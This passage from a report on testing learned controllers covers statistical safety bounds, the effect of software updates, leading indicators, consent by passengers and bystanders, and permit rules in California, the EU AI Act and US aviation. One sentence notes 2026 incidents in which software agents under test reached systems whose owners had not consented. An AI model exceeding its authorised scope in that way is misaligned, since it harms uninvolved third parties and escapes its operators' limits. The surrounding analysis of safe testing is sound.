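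A single mishap destroys the confidence built up in this way. Bishop and colleagues defend this for early trials, because a car that met the target would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident in its first 100,000 kilometres. An accident that early is therefore a strong sign that the car doesn't meet the target. They say the method is inadequate for a large fleet in long service, where even a safe car will eventually have accidents.

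The assessor also has to work out the worst case again for each question, because the least favourable distribution for a claim about the failure rate differs from the one for a claim about the next month. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* shows that using one in place of the other produces results that are too optimistic, even though the assessor believes they are conservative.

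### Independent tests in the right conditions

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent. Suppose an operator pushes the robot 100 times on each of ten floors, with no falls. If the floor alone decides whether the robot falls, the operator has run only ten independent tests. The upper bound on the share of floors that would make it fall is then 25.9 per cent, instead of the 0.3 per cent that 1,000 independent tests would give. Similarly, testing twenty cars with the same software in the same storm provides much less evidence than testing in twenty separate storms.

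Bishop and colleagues consider independence an acceptable approximation when mishaps are rare. This is more convincing for a fleet spread over a city than for repeated runs on one track. When tests come in groups, the operator can calculate the uncertainty from the groups rather than from individual tests. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks from software agents, does this by resampling its 76 source tasks, keeping all the cases derived from each task together.

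Test conditions must also resemble those the controller will face. If only 1,000 of a car's 50,000 clean miles were in rain, the record rules out only rates above one event in 333 miles for driving in rain. The full 50,000 miles would be misleading evidence for a move to a rainier city. *CUBICS* (2026) therefore models failure probabilities separately for each driving situation. Each situation then has fewer miles of data, so its bound is looser.

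An operator can also make the tests harder than normal use. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) explains when this supports a claim about easier conditions. The kinds of situation that are more likely to cause failures must be more frequent in the test than in service, and each kind must be equally difficult in both. For a learned controller, it is hard to know which situations those are. An engineer might add fog and heavy traffic when the camera network is actually more likely to fail on well-lit runway markings.

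### What survives a software update

The calculations also assume that the controller stays the same, so strictly speaking, every update resets the record to zero. The international safety standard IEC 61508 comes close to this, because it accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues find this too severe, since a small change rarely makes a system much less reliable. The old record still counts as evidence, but it is hard to say how much.

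They propose that the assessor state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, and why. Adding an independent safety monitor that can only stop the car is a good reason for confidence. Removing a known fault is a somewhat weaker reason, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Removing it by retraining a network is weaker still, because retraining can change the network's behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault. The assessor could look at how often the developer's earlier updates made something worse.

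*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* shows how much depends on this judgment. Suppose the old version has completed the 69 million miles without a death that justified its claim, and the operator wants to make the same claim for the new version:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
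| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the old version had a strong prior of its own, whereas the case for the new version rests only on its resemblance to the old one. If separate evidence, such as fresh proofs and simulations, justified the same 90 per cent prior for the new version, assessing it from the beginning would take 69 million miles.

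A clean test record is also weaker evidence when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. Difficult situations make up 14 per cent of the winter scenarios and 9 per cent of the summer ones, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. Then 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace only about 120 clean summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether winter is a good guide to summer. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

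More of the evidence remains valid after an update if the monitor and backup controller are unchanged, as on the X-62A, because tests that they respond correctly to a given fault still apply. But Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody can measure a monitor's effectiveness separately from the vehicle it protects. Suppose a monitor caught 99 per cent of the old controller's dangerous commands, nearly all of which were late braking. If the new controller brakes on time but sometimes drifts into the next lane, that figure is a poor guide to how many of its dangerous commands the monitor will catch. After an update, the operator should therefore repeat the fault-injection tests with the kinds of mistake the new version makes.

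### Near misses and other early signs

Serious accidents are too rare to count in a trial, so operators count more frequent events instead. Safety researchers call accidents *lagging indicators* and the substitutes *leading indicators*. Common leading indicators are near misses, hard braking, monitor triggers and *disengagements*, in which control passes from the automated system to a human driver.

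Counting hard-braking events can give an estimate of the crash rate from far less driving than counting crashes. Suppose one hard-braking event in 500 ends in a crash. A car that brakes hard ten times in 100,000 miles would then crash about once in 5 million miles. Estimating that rate from crashes alone would take many millions of miles of driving. But if the one-in-500 ratio comes from human drivers, it may be wrong for a car that reacts faster or misses different hazards.

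To validate an indicator, the operator has to show that it rises and falls with harm. It could check whether the roads and software versions with the most hard braking also have the most minor collisions, which happen often enough to measure. An indicator that tracks minor collisions well might still not track deaths, which can have different causes. The operator should also repeat the check after an update.

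The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In the comparison of cut-ins described earlier, those ahead of Waymo cars looked more dangerous when judged by the median gap, but less dangerous when judged by the share of very short gaps. A count of hard-braking events can also mislead, because a feature like Uber's one-second delay on emergency braking could have kept the count low while making the car more dangerous.

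Disengagement counts are especially easy to misread. Consider two versions of a controller:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Disengagements | 100 | 40 |
| Disengagements that prevented a collision, according to replay | 4 | 16 |

The total number of disengagements has fallen by 60 per cent, but the safety drivers now prevent four times as many collisions. The total can also fall because the operator has moved to easier roads, or because its drivers have begun to trust the car and wait longer before taking over. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* accepts that the trend in disengagements can help a company plan its work, but rejects basing a safety claim on an extrapolation of that trend.

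The third row of the table depends on replaying each intervention. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a replay may also have to model how other road users would have reacted. The result then depends on that model, so the operator should report doubtful cases separately instead of forcing them into one category.

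A count of monitor triggers also leaves out the dangers that the monitor missed. Salako and Muhammad give a made-up log of 50,000 monitor decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only the total of four failures, an assessor couldn't tell whether the monitor was raising false alarms or missing dangers. They show that records this coarse can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. To find missed dangers, the operator could review a random sample of driving in which the monitor didn't trigger.

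### The data a permit should require

Counts of events are hard to interpret without the distance or time in which they occurred. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, compared with 2.1 crashes per million miles for human drivers. These rates can't show whether autonomous or human driving is safer, because the incidents include near misses and software anomalies that no driver would report to the police, and they come from several jurisdictions, while the autonomous miles come only from California.

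California's new rules require data on miles travelled, system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, and expand the reporting of collisions. That is a good basis. For a trial of a learned controller, the permit should require:

- the distance, hours or number of runs for each software version, divided by conditions such as rain, darkness and type of road;
- the date and content of each update, with the reasons for believing that the new version is no worse;
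- every collision and system failure, with its type and severity, including those for which the operator blames someone else;
- every intervention by the monitor, safety driver or remote supervisor, with the sensor data from before it and the result of any replay;
- near misses and hard braking, measured against thresholds that the operator fixed before the trial;
- every run that the operator cancelled, stopped early or left out of the results, with the reason.

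Detailed recording is feasible, at least for a trial. Salako and Muhammad cite a large American field test of connected vehicles that recorded vehicle and sensor data ten times a second, with synchronised video that analysts later reviewed.

Abandoned runs matter because operators often stop a test when it starts to go wrong. Suppose the operator of the balancing robot plans 100 pushes, completes 80 without a fall and abandons 20 because the robot was wobbling. If the operator reports only the 80, the bound on the failure rate is 3.7 per cent. If half of the abandoned runs would have ended in a fall, the failure rate over all 100 pushes would have been 10 per cent. The operator should therefore count the abandoned runs as failures unless it can show otherwise.

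The permit should also fix the number of tests in advance and forbid the operator to restart the count after a failure without reporting the earlier series. A robot that falls once in 1,000 pushes has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 pushes without a fall. An operator that made 20 attempts would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one clean series to show the oversight body.

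## What operators, participants and bystanders can consent to

Even a good test record leaves some chance that a trial will injure someone. Safety drivers and test pilots can agree to take that risk, and their agreement can justify a trial that would otherwise be wrong. Bystanders usually haven't agreed to it. An oversight body therefore has to know what each person's agreement covers and how to protect people who can't be asked.

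### Waiving one's own claim

Everyone has a claim that other people should not seriously endanger them, and consent waives that claim. *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* (Segal and Wendler, 2024) gives the example of a person who lets someone into their home. Walking in uninvited would be wrong, but the owner's agreement makes it permissible. The owner can't give permission to enter the house next door, because the claim over that house belongs to the neighbour.

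An operator that owns a balancing robot can accept the risk that it will break. If the operator leases the robot, the leasing company has to agree too. A safety driver can accept a risk to himself, but neither he nor the operator can accept one on a pedestrian's behalf. If the driver and a pedestrian each face a one-in-100,000 chance of serious injury, the driver's consent covers only his own risk. *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research* similarly argues that participants have no right to decide on risks to third parties.

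Consent counts only if the person can decide, understands the relevant information, chooses freely and communicates the choice. Segal and Wendler argue that some risks are too high even with valid consent. They imagine a study that exposes ten adults to a 50 per cent risk of death, for a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a slightly better treatment for a common illness. They consider the study unacceptable even if all ten adults agree and enough people have the illness for the expected benefit to outweigh the five expected deaths. People make mistakes about their own interests and would rarely gain from being able to permit something so dangerous, so they are better off if their consent cannot permit it.

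Libertarians object to limits on research risk because they think competent adults should decide what happens to their own bodies. This is a serious objection to banning moderately dangerous work, but it is weaker when an operator invites people to take an extreme risk for little benefit. Segal and Wendler leave the exact limit to the judgment of reasonable people. Other commentators compare research with living organ donation and firefighting, in which adults also accept risks for others. An oversight body could use such comparisons to limit the risk to test pilots and safety drivers, however willing they are. The law may also set a limit. Różyńska recommends in *A few remarks on limits of research risks and research payments* that ethics committees check, usually with a legal adviser, whether a competent person can legally consent to the risk.

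### Passengers, employees and network owners

An adult offered a free ride in a test car can accept the risk if they have read a clear page about it and could easily take a bus instead. Their consent is weaker if they tapped "accept" under forty pages of terms, or if the test car is their only way home at night. Children can't consent for themselves. When medical research offers no direct benefit to participants who can't consent, most guidelines allow only minimal risk or slightly more. By that standard, an early trial shouldn't carry children.

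The operator also has to describe a risk that it doesn't know. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) points out that the information a rational person would want is sometimes unavailable for a new technology. People can still consent to an uncertain risk, but the operator has to be honest about the uncertainty. If a test car has completed 3,000 rides without an injury, the company could tell passengers that this record alone rules out only injury rates above about one in 1,000 rides. It should ask regular passengers for consent again after a software update that could change the risk.

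Employees may find it harder to refuse. A safety driver who expects to lose her job if she turns down a test hasn't chosen freely, even if she signs the form. The employer can offer other work at the same pay and let any driver stop a run without giving a reason. The driver also needs to know how much depends on her. In a car like Uber's, which suppressed emergency braking for one second, she would have to know that only she could brake hard during that second.

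Consent to testing a software agent is difficult when the target network is connected to other people's networks. Suppose a retailer lets an agent attack its servers, which hold the payment details of 20,000 customers, exchange orders with a supplier and run on a cloud company's machines. The retailer can consent to the break-in for itself, but it can't waive the customers' claim to privacy or accept an outage on the supplier's behalf. In the 2026 incidents, agents similarly reached systems whose owners had not agreed to anything.

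The operator could replace the customer records with invented ones, disconnect the supplier and ask the cloud company for permission. It should also check that whoever signs for the retailer is authorised to. If the network can't be disconnected from the people who depend on it, as when a power company supplies a city, the owner's consent isn't enough. The oversight body then has to judge the risk to those people as it would the risk to pedestrians.

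### Whether every bystander has to agree

Research ethics has no settled rule for bystanders. *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials* reviews the main guidelines and finds that some hardly address bystanders, while others give them more protection than they give participants. Most of the debate concerns medical studies, such as trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers who might then infect others.

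One view is that everyone exposed to a risk must consent to it. A pedestrian's life matters as much as a safety driver's, so it seems unfair to ask only the driver. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, credits Holly Fernandez Lynch with a version of this point. American regulations require participants' consent but set no specific limits on risks to bystanders, which is hard to reconcile with the moral equality of the two groups. Darryl Macer applies the idea to genetically modified insects, writing that researchers should obtain consent from anyone a release might affect.

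In practice this rule would prohibit almost every trial near the public. Suppose 2,000 people use a street during a trial, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that all of them agree is 14 per cent. Steel also gives a reason to reject the rule even where asking everyone is feasible. Driving his car very slightly endangers pedestrians, while staying at home very slightly increases the chance that his floor will collapse onto the neighbour below. He has to do one or the other, so the pedestrians and the neighbour can't all have a veto.

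A less demanding standard lets researchers proceed without bystanders' consent if the risk to them is close to zero. An expert panel recommended this in 2017 for proposed trials that would infect volunteers with the Zika virus. Steel reports that the panel reasoned that third parties generally can't know about the risks, protect themselves from them or consent to them. Some of these problems are less severe in a road trial, because researchers can use signs and letters to tell people when the cars will be running, and some people can take another route. But a small child can't use that information, and someone who lives on the test street can't easily stay away from it.

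Frowe (2019), in *Bystanders, risks, and consent*, objects that such a low limit ignores what the research could achieve. Suppose two trials each expose 1,000 residents to a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury. The limit would treat them alike even if one tested braking software that could prevent dozens of deaths a year and the other tested a faster way to deliver takeaways.

Frowe argues that researchers may sometimes expose bystanders to significant risks of even serious harm without their consent. She thinks harming people as a side effect is easier to justify than using them. Researchers who infect a volunteer use the volunteer's body to obtain their results, which is very hard to justify without consent. If the volunteer accidentally infects a neighbour, the neighbour's illness is still a serious harm, but it isn't part of the method.

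A drone that might crash outside its test field puts people living nearby at risk only as a side effect, because the operator would learn just as much if nobody lived there. Some road trials fit this description less well. An operator who wants to find out how a car copes with pedestrians who step into the road needs pedestrians near the car, so exposing them to risk is part of the method rather than a side effect. The operator should use briefed volunteers for such tests wherever possible.

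Allowing more risk for a greater benefit gives operators a reason to exaggerate the benefit. An oversight body could respond by setting a maximum risk for each bystander, regardless of the expected benefit. Below that maximum, it could permit a trial only if the likely benefit justifies the risk and no safer test would provide the same information.

### Who should protect third parties

In the United States, committees called institutional review boards (IRBs) review research on people. According to *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects*, the federal rules require researchers to minimise risks to research subjects but contain nothing about third parties.

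David Resnik and Richard Sharp argue that IRBs should consider third parties anyway, because researchers have a general duty to avoid causing harm. An IRB is also well placed to notice dangers to others because it is already examining the study. *Third-Party Risks in Research* (Hausman 2007) describes a case that seems to support them. Doctors at the University of Wisconsin wanted to transplant a monkey's liver into a dying patient until a human liver became available. The patient had little to lose, but the transplant could have introduced a new infectious disease into the human population. The IRB reviewed only the risks to the patient, but not until it was assured that others knew about the danger to the public.

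Hausman agrees that somebody has to assess such dangers but gives four reasons why it shouldn't be an IRB:

- Protecting third parties requires general policies, and IRBs neither make policy nor coordinate their decisions.
- Research without human subjects can also endanger the public, and IRBs don't review it.
- A board that has to protect third parties may protect participants less well.
- Third parties usually haven't consented and receive no compensating benefit, so they need stricter standards, but a board responsible for both groups would probably apply the same ones.

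The point about research without human subjects matters most for learned controllers. An engineering team that tests a car's braking software may not regard anyone as a research subject, in which case no ethics board would see the plan. A transport or aviation authority is better placed than an ethics board to set one standard for all such trials. But if an ethics board reviews a trial and notices a danger to bystanders, it should tell that authority, since otherwise each body may assume the other has dealt with it.

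Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018), who had served on the Zika panel, propose a new kind of review for difficult cases in *Bystander risk social value and ethics of human research*. The Hastings Center reports that the panel considered a human challenge trial, in which volunteers are deliberately infected, justifiable in principle if it adequately protected participants and bystanders. But the panel advised against it at the time because it wasn't clear that the trial would speed up a vaccine enough to justify the risks. Judging this required knowledge of other vaccine research, which an ordinary review board may not have.

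The University of Washington's *Clinical trials' ethical liability* proposes choosing a small group of experts from a national database for each such trial. They would publish an opinion on its merits and the precautions it needs. This would be too slow and expensive for every drone flight, but it suits a company's first driverless fleet in a city. An opinion alone wouldn't stop a dangerous trial, so an authority would still have to decide whether to allow it. Publication would at least let residents see why the authority accepted a risk to them.

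### The comparison with ordinary driving

Drivers impose a small risk of death on every pedestrian they pass, and people do not generally expect them to get each pedestrian's consent first. An operator might argue that it should not need pedestrians' consent to run its test cars either.

People tolerate one another's driving partly because they benefit from it. Most people drive, and those who don't still rely on buses, deliveries and ambulances. A test car may drive all day without carrying anyone. If the trial succeeds, the company and its future customers will benefit, but the pedestrians the car passes may not be among them. *Requirements for ethics committee review for studies submitted to Implementation Science* similarly notes that people face risks all the time, including when they drive, but that research exposes them to risk largely for the benefit of others.

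The comparison also assumes that the test car is about as safe as an ordinary one, which is often what the trial is meant to find out. At the American rate of one reported injury per 1.3 million miles, 10,000 miles of ordinary driving cause about 0.008 injuries. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the test car is as safe as an ordinary car and a 10 per cent chance that it injures people 20 times as often. The expected number of injuries is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 times the ordinary figure, or about 0.022. Even if the comparison with ordinary driving justifies the first 0.008, the operator still has to justify the remaining 0.014.

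The people exposed to the tests may also not be the ones who benefit. A company could test its cars for two years in a poor district and then open its service in a rich one. It could reduce this unfairness by spreading the test routes across the city and offering the service first in the districts where it tested.

Learner drivers are a closer comparison than experienced ones. Learners are more dangerous than average, yet society lets them practise on public roads without asking pedestrians. Nearly every driver was once a learner, so the people who bear the risk have usually benefited from the same arrangement. An instructor who understands beginners' mistakes also sits beside the learner. A learned controller may make unfamiliar mistakes, and a fleet running the same software may make them all at once. The comparison therefore supports supervised trials on quiet roads much better than a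 large driverless fleet.

### Van de Poel's conditions

If bystanders can't all consent, other conditions have to protect them. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when there is too little operating experience to judge its risks and benefits. Introducing such a technology is in effect an experiment on society.

The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger suggested that a representative group could consent for people with similar interests and exposure. Van de Poel points out that each member still has a veto if the group must be unanimous, and that it is doubtful whether a majority decision is still informed consent. He therefore starts from four principles of medical ethics (avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly) and compares them with three codes for research on people to derive 16 conditions for experiments with technology.

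Seven of the conditions aim to prevent harm. Researchers should first use other reasonable ways to learn about the risks, then monitor the experiment, contain the danger, scale up deliberately and be ready to stop. They should also keep the design flexible and avoid undermining society's ability to cope with surprises. For example, a city testing ambulance-dispatch software shouldn't dismiss its human dispatchers before the trial ends. Two further conditions are a reasonable expectation of social benefit and a clear division of responsibilities.

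The other seven concern autonomy and justice. For a trial of ten driverless cars in a town, they could lead to measures like these:

| Condition | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| The people exposed are informed | Letters and street signs describe the known risks and say which risks are uncertain |
| A democratically legitimate body approves the experiment | The elected council votes on this trial |
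| The people exposed can influence it | Residents can propose changes to the routes and hours, and can request a halt |
| They can withdraw | The cars keep to a few published routes and times that people can avoid |
| Vulnerable people are left out, receive extra protection or benefit particularly | The cars stay away from schools and care homes |
| Risks and benefits are fairly distributed | The routes include rich and poor districts |
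| Harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated | The operator pays for injuries without a long dispute |

Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet. A passenger can get out of a test car, but a resident of the test street would have to stay away from her own home. Van de Poel describes his conditions as a framework for argument rather than a checklist, and accepts that strong moral reasons can override one of them. If residents can't withdraw, the operator should make up for it in other ways, such as lower speeds or a say in the testing hours.

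**Collective approval** can replace individual consent for small risks of shared activities, as when a community sets speed limits without asking each pedestrian. Steel goes further and argues that researchers already have the community's permission if they follow the laws of a legitimate democratic state. This seems too permissive for a trial that no law anticipated. In Arizona, for example, Uber could test its cars without any official having weighed the risk to pedestrians. Van de Poel's requirement that a legitimate body approve the experiment itself is better in such cases.

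A majority can also vote to place the risk on a minority. For example, a town of 10,000 people could vote to send every test car down a street where 50 people live. The conditions on fairness and vulnerable people are meant to prevent this. A council has no authority over people outside its area, so its approval can't cover an agent that reaches computers in another country.

Community engagement, such as public meetings and advisory boards, can improve a trial. For example, a resident might tell the operator that children cut across a car park on their way to school. But 40 people at a meeting can't waive the claims of the other 9,960 residents. Steel therefore sees engagement mainly as a way to make research better and more respectful, and only rarely as a way to obtain permission.

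He makes an exception for some communities whose government doesn't represent them, comparing them to an unconscious patient without relatives. Doctors treat such a patient at once if delay is dangerous and nearly anyone would want the treatment, but they wait if the choice depends heavily on the patient's values and the patient may soon wake up. By the same reasoning, a trial of flood-warning drones might go ahead in a district that the authorities neglect, while a trial of police robots there should wait until residents have had a real say.

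Compensation makes up for some of the harm but doesn't give the operator permission to cause it. Paying each household before the trial counts as consent only if the household can refuse the payment and avoid the risk. No payment restores a life, so an operator can't justify a preventable danger by buying more insurance.

Sharing data can increase the benefit of a trial and reduce the need for others. If one operator publishes how its car failed in fog, competitors may not have to discover the same problem on public roads. This is a reason to approve the trial, but it doesn't mean that anyone has waived a claim. But Hausman notes that a study's findings can harm people, as can the study itself. For example, a detailed description of how to make a car fail to detect a pedestrian could help an attacker. The recordings may also show people who never agreed to appear in them. *Acceptance of Mobile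 Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* warns that people near a participant's sensors don't count as human subjects, so an ethics board may not consider their rights. An operator can reduce this problem by blurring faces and number plates before sharing the data.

### Consent under the EU AI Act

Articles 60(4)(i) and 61 of the EU's AI Act require informed consent from the "subjects" of tests of certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions. The Act defines subjects as people who participate in the test. *Recital 141* (AI Act Service Desk), which explains the purpose of these rules, mentions an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would prevent the test.

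Suppose a city tests a learned controller that sets its traffic lights, a use that the Act can treat as high-risk. The engineers in the control room are clearly participants, but the 30,000 drivers who pass the lights each day may not be. If the drivers count as subjects, the city needs consent from each of them, which would make the test impossible. If they don't, the consent rules give them no right to refuse, even though a wrong signal could injure them. Pedestrians at the crossings are in the same position.

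The second reading is probably the only workable one, so bystanders have to rely on the Act's other safeguards. Those in the recital include a test plan for the authorities, a time limit, oversight by competent staff and the ability to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A person can reconsider a job application that the system rejected, but reversing a decision doesn't help once two cars have collided because both had a green light. The authority that receives the plan should therefore ask how the city will prevent conflicting green lights, for example with separate hardware that blocks them.

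The recital also distinguishes consent to take part in a test from consent to the use of personal data. A driver's agreement to take part wouldn't by itself let the city store camera images of her journeys.

### Consent in American spaceflight

American law requires passengers on a commercial spacecraft to give informed consent, but protects people on the ground, who don't sign anything, with numerical limits on risk. Under Part 460 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the operator must tell each passenger in writing about the known hazards and the vehicle's safety record. It must also say that there may be unknown hazards and that the government hasn't certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people. The passenger can ask questions before signing a consent form that names the vehicle. The crew also receive written notice that the vehicle isn't certified.

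Passengers can waive their own claims, so they can legally accept a danger that nobody can measure well. The operator can't use their consent forms to justify a risk to people under the flight path, who have waived nothing. The forms are a good model for trials of learned controllers, because operators use them to tell passengers plainly that some hazards are unknown.

Participants and bystanders are harder to separate on a road. A rocket can fly over the sea, far from bystanders, but a test car may pass within a metre of a cyclist. A steering fault that endangers the passenger will often endanger the cyclist too. A road authority therefore can't accept a high risk of losing control just because the passengers have agreed to it.

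Workers at neighbouring launch sites don't clearly belong to either group. The launch rules allow each of them ten times the individual risk allowed for a member of the public. If a site launched 50 times a year at the limit, a neighbouring worker exposed to every launch would have a one-in-2,000 chance of becoming a casualty each year, compared with one in 20,000 for a member of the public with the same exposure. One defence of the difference is that these workers chose jobs at a launch site and can be trained and warned. Their employers may also launch rockets that endanger the neighbours in return, so the arrangement has some of the mutual benefit that makes ordinary driving acceptable.

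Taking a job near a launch site isn't the same as consenting to each launch by another company, and a worker who can't afford to resign has little choice. A looser risk limit for these workers is easier to defend if they know about it and can move somewhere safer during a launch without losing pay. An authority should check for the same conditions before it allows a higher risk to people who work near a trial of a learned controller, such as warehouse staff who share a floor with a test robot.

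## How test permits are decided

Bystanders can't refuse a trial, so they depend on the authority that decides whether to permit it. The table compares the procedures in California's road-test rules, two articles of the EU's AI Act and the US rules for experimental aircraft.

| | California road tests | AI Act, Article 60 | AI Act, Article 60a | US experimental aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Automated cars and lorries | Listed high-risk uses, and products such as toys and lifts | Vehicles, trains, certain aircraft and similar products | Aircraft flown for research and development |
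| What the applicant files | A description of its safety case, with details of vehicles, drivers and insurance | A testing plan | A testing plan under a national framework | The purpose, the area and the expected time or number of flights |
| Who decides | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | National market surveillance authority | National authority responsible for the product | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
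| If the authority doesn't answer | No permit | Approval after 30 days, if national law allows it | No agreed plan, so no test | No certificate |
| Main limits | Two-year permit for declared conditions | Six months, plus six on notice; reversible decisions | Six months, plus six on notice | Assigned flight area; no paying passengers |
| What opens the next stage | 50,000 or 500,000 miles and a new application | The Act has no further test stage | A national framework could add one | Evidence that the aircraft is controllable and has no hazardous characteristics |

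### California's three stages

The California DMV requires a manufacturer to test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for commercial deployment. According to the law firm Covington, a light vehicle needs at least 100,000 miles in total before driverless deployment, and a heavy one needs a million, including 200,000 in California.

Before the first stage, the manufacturer must test the vehicle in controlled conditions that imitate each declared domain as closely as practicable, under the January 2026 draft of California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It must also identify every vehicle and its software version, and show that it could pay $5 million in damages. The application fee is $3,600 for up to ten vehicles and 20 test drivers.

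The safety case covers 14 areas, including the manufacturer's testing, its response to incidents and, for driverless vehicles, delays in the link to remote assistants. The California DMV asks for a description of the evidence rather than the evidence itself, which it expects to be "highly technical and voluminous". Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so manufacturers must state which standards and methods they used.

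Under the draft, the DMV has ten business days to tell the applicant whether all the documents have arrived. It then reviews their content. This review has no deadline, and the application is not automatically approved if the DMV doesn't respond. The DMV gives the applicant a reasonable time to correct any deficiencies, and refuses the permit if they remain. Covington points out that the DMV has wide discretion. It approves a test application that is "sufficient", and it approves deployment if testing has convinced it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

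A manufacturer needs a modified permit to make any of seven kinds of change, such as to the level of automation or the days of operation. To get one, it must drive more miles and have its safety case reviewed again. Before expanding driverless testing into new conditions, the manufacturer must test in those conditions with a safety driver. Flight testers use a similar step-by-step method.

Makers of heavy vehicles can count some miles driven in other states if the conditions there are the same as, or comparable to, those in California. The DMV compares the type of road, speeds, lanes, climate, signs and markings. These criteria would suit a human driver, but a learned controller may fail because of a difference that people hardly notice. The manufacturer should therefore also test for such differences.

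Late in the rulemaking, the DMV dropped a proposal that manufacturers send it a revised safety case within ten days of any material change, because companies said it was unclear what counted as material. The DMV now sees the safety case only when a manufacturer applies or when the DMV asks for it. A software update that falls outside the seven changes could so introduce a fault like the one around school buses without the DMV having seen the revised safety case.

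The DMV also replaced reports of disengagements with reports of system failures. The total number of disengagements is a poor measure of safety because, as manufacturers had argued, it includes routine and precautionary takeovers. But manufacturers must now report a takeover only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. If a network runs exactly as built but steers towards a cyclist, and the test driver takes over, the manufacturer could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The DMV could fix this by requiring manufacturers to report every takeover that prevented a collision, whatever the cause.

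### Articles 57 and 60 of the AI Act

The AI Act generally exempts testing done before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744, changed the rules for these tests. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the new wording.

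Article 60 lets a developer test a high-risk system outside a regulatory sandbox. The developer sends the national market surveillance authority a plan describing the test's aims, method, location, timing and monitoring, and the people involved. The European Commission is to specify the plan's details in implementing acts.

Where national law provides for approval by silence, the Act treats both the test and the plan as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. Elsewhere the developer has to wait for an authorisation. The 30-day rule protects developers from an authority that never replies, but an overworked authority could approve a dangerous test by default without reading the plan. National governments can prevent this by requiring an explicit decision on any test that could injure bystanders.

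A test can last up to six months. The developer can extend it by another six without a second approval if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. The authority can inspect the test without warning. Article 60 sets no numerical limit on the risk to bystanders and doesn't require a mild first stage. When the test ends, the developer reports the outcome and can prepare the product for sale, which usually involves assessing its own compliance with the Act.

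A developer can instead apply to join a regulatory sandbox under Article 57. The developer and the authority then have to agree on a plan, which includes safeguards for any test in real-world conditions. This route suits a learned controller with unknown limits better than approval by silence, because the authority has to take part. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and their results, and the bodies that later assess the product have to take it "positively into account". The report could speed up that assessment, but it doesn't certify that the product is safe.

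The original Act required every member state to have a sandbox operating by August 2026. The amendment moved the date to 2 August 2027. A state can also meet the obligation by joining an existing sandbox. The Commission's detailed rules must ensure that applicants receive a decision within three months.

### Article 60a and physical control

Cars, trains and certain aircraft already have their own European safety laws, and most of the AI Act doesn't apply to them directly. The amendment added Article 60a, under which member states "may allow" tests of these products. A state that does so has to adopt a framework, alone or with other states, and notify the Commission before using it. An operator therefore needs to check the law of the country where it wants to test.

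Under such a framework, the operator and the authority responsible for that kind of product must agree on a testing plan. Article 60a adopts Article 60's conditions on duration, consent, vulnerable people and supervision by qualified staff, along with several others. It omits the rule on approval by silence and the last condition in Article 60's list, that the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded".

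This reversibility condition suits software that ranks job applicants, but nobody can reverse a collision. Read strictly, the condition would rule out almost any test in which a learned controller moves a heavy machine near people, which is probably why Article 60a omits it.

The omission also removes a useful safeguard, because a safety driver or backup controller can still ignore the learned controller's next command. A national framework should therefore include an equivalent condition for machines, requiring that the vehicle can reach a safe stop without the learned controller from every state the permit allows. The operator could support this claim with the braking calculations and fault-injection tests described earlier. For example, if a van can't stop before the end of a blind bend when its controller fails, it has to enter the bend more slowly.

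The wording creates a smaller problem with consent. Article 60a adopts the consent rules of Article 61, which require the operator to tell people how to ask for a decision to be reversed. A passenger in a test car can't usefully make such a request. The operator would do better to explain how to stop the car and say that some manoeuvres can't be undone.

Article 60a requires a high level of protection for health and safety but doesn't define that level. It also prevents requirements in the product's own safety law from blocking a test, to the extent necessary to make the test possible. A rule written for finished cars may therefore be set aside during a trial, which makes the conditions in the framework and the agreed plan more important.

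### Experimental aircraft

Aviation authorities have long allowed people to fly aircraft that have not been shown to meet the usual standards. In the United States, an operator can apply for an experimental certificate for research and development under Part 21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The operator describes the aircraft, the purpose of the experiment, the flight area and the expected time or number of flights. The FAA can inspect the aircraft and ask for any other information it needs to protect the public.

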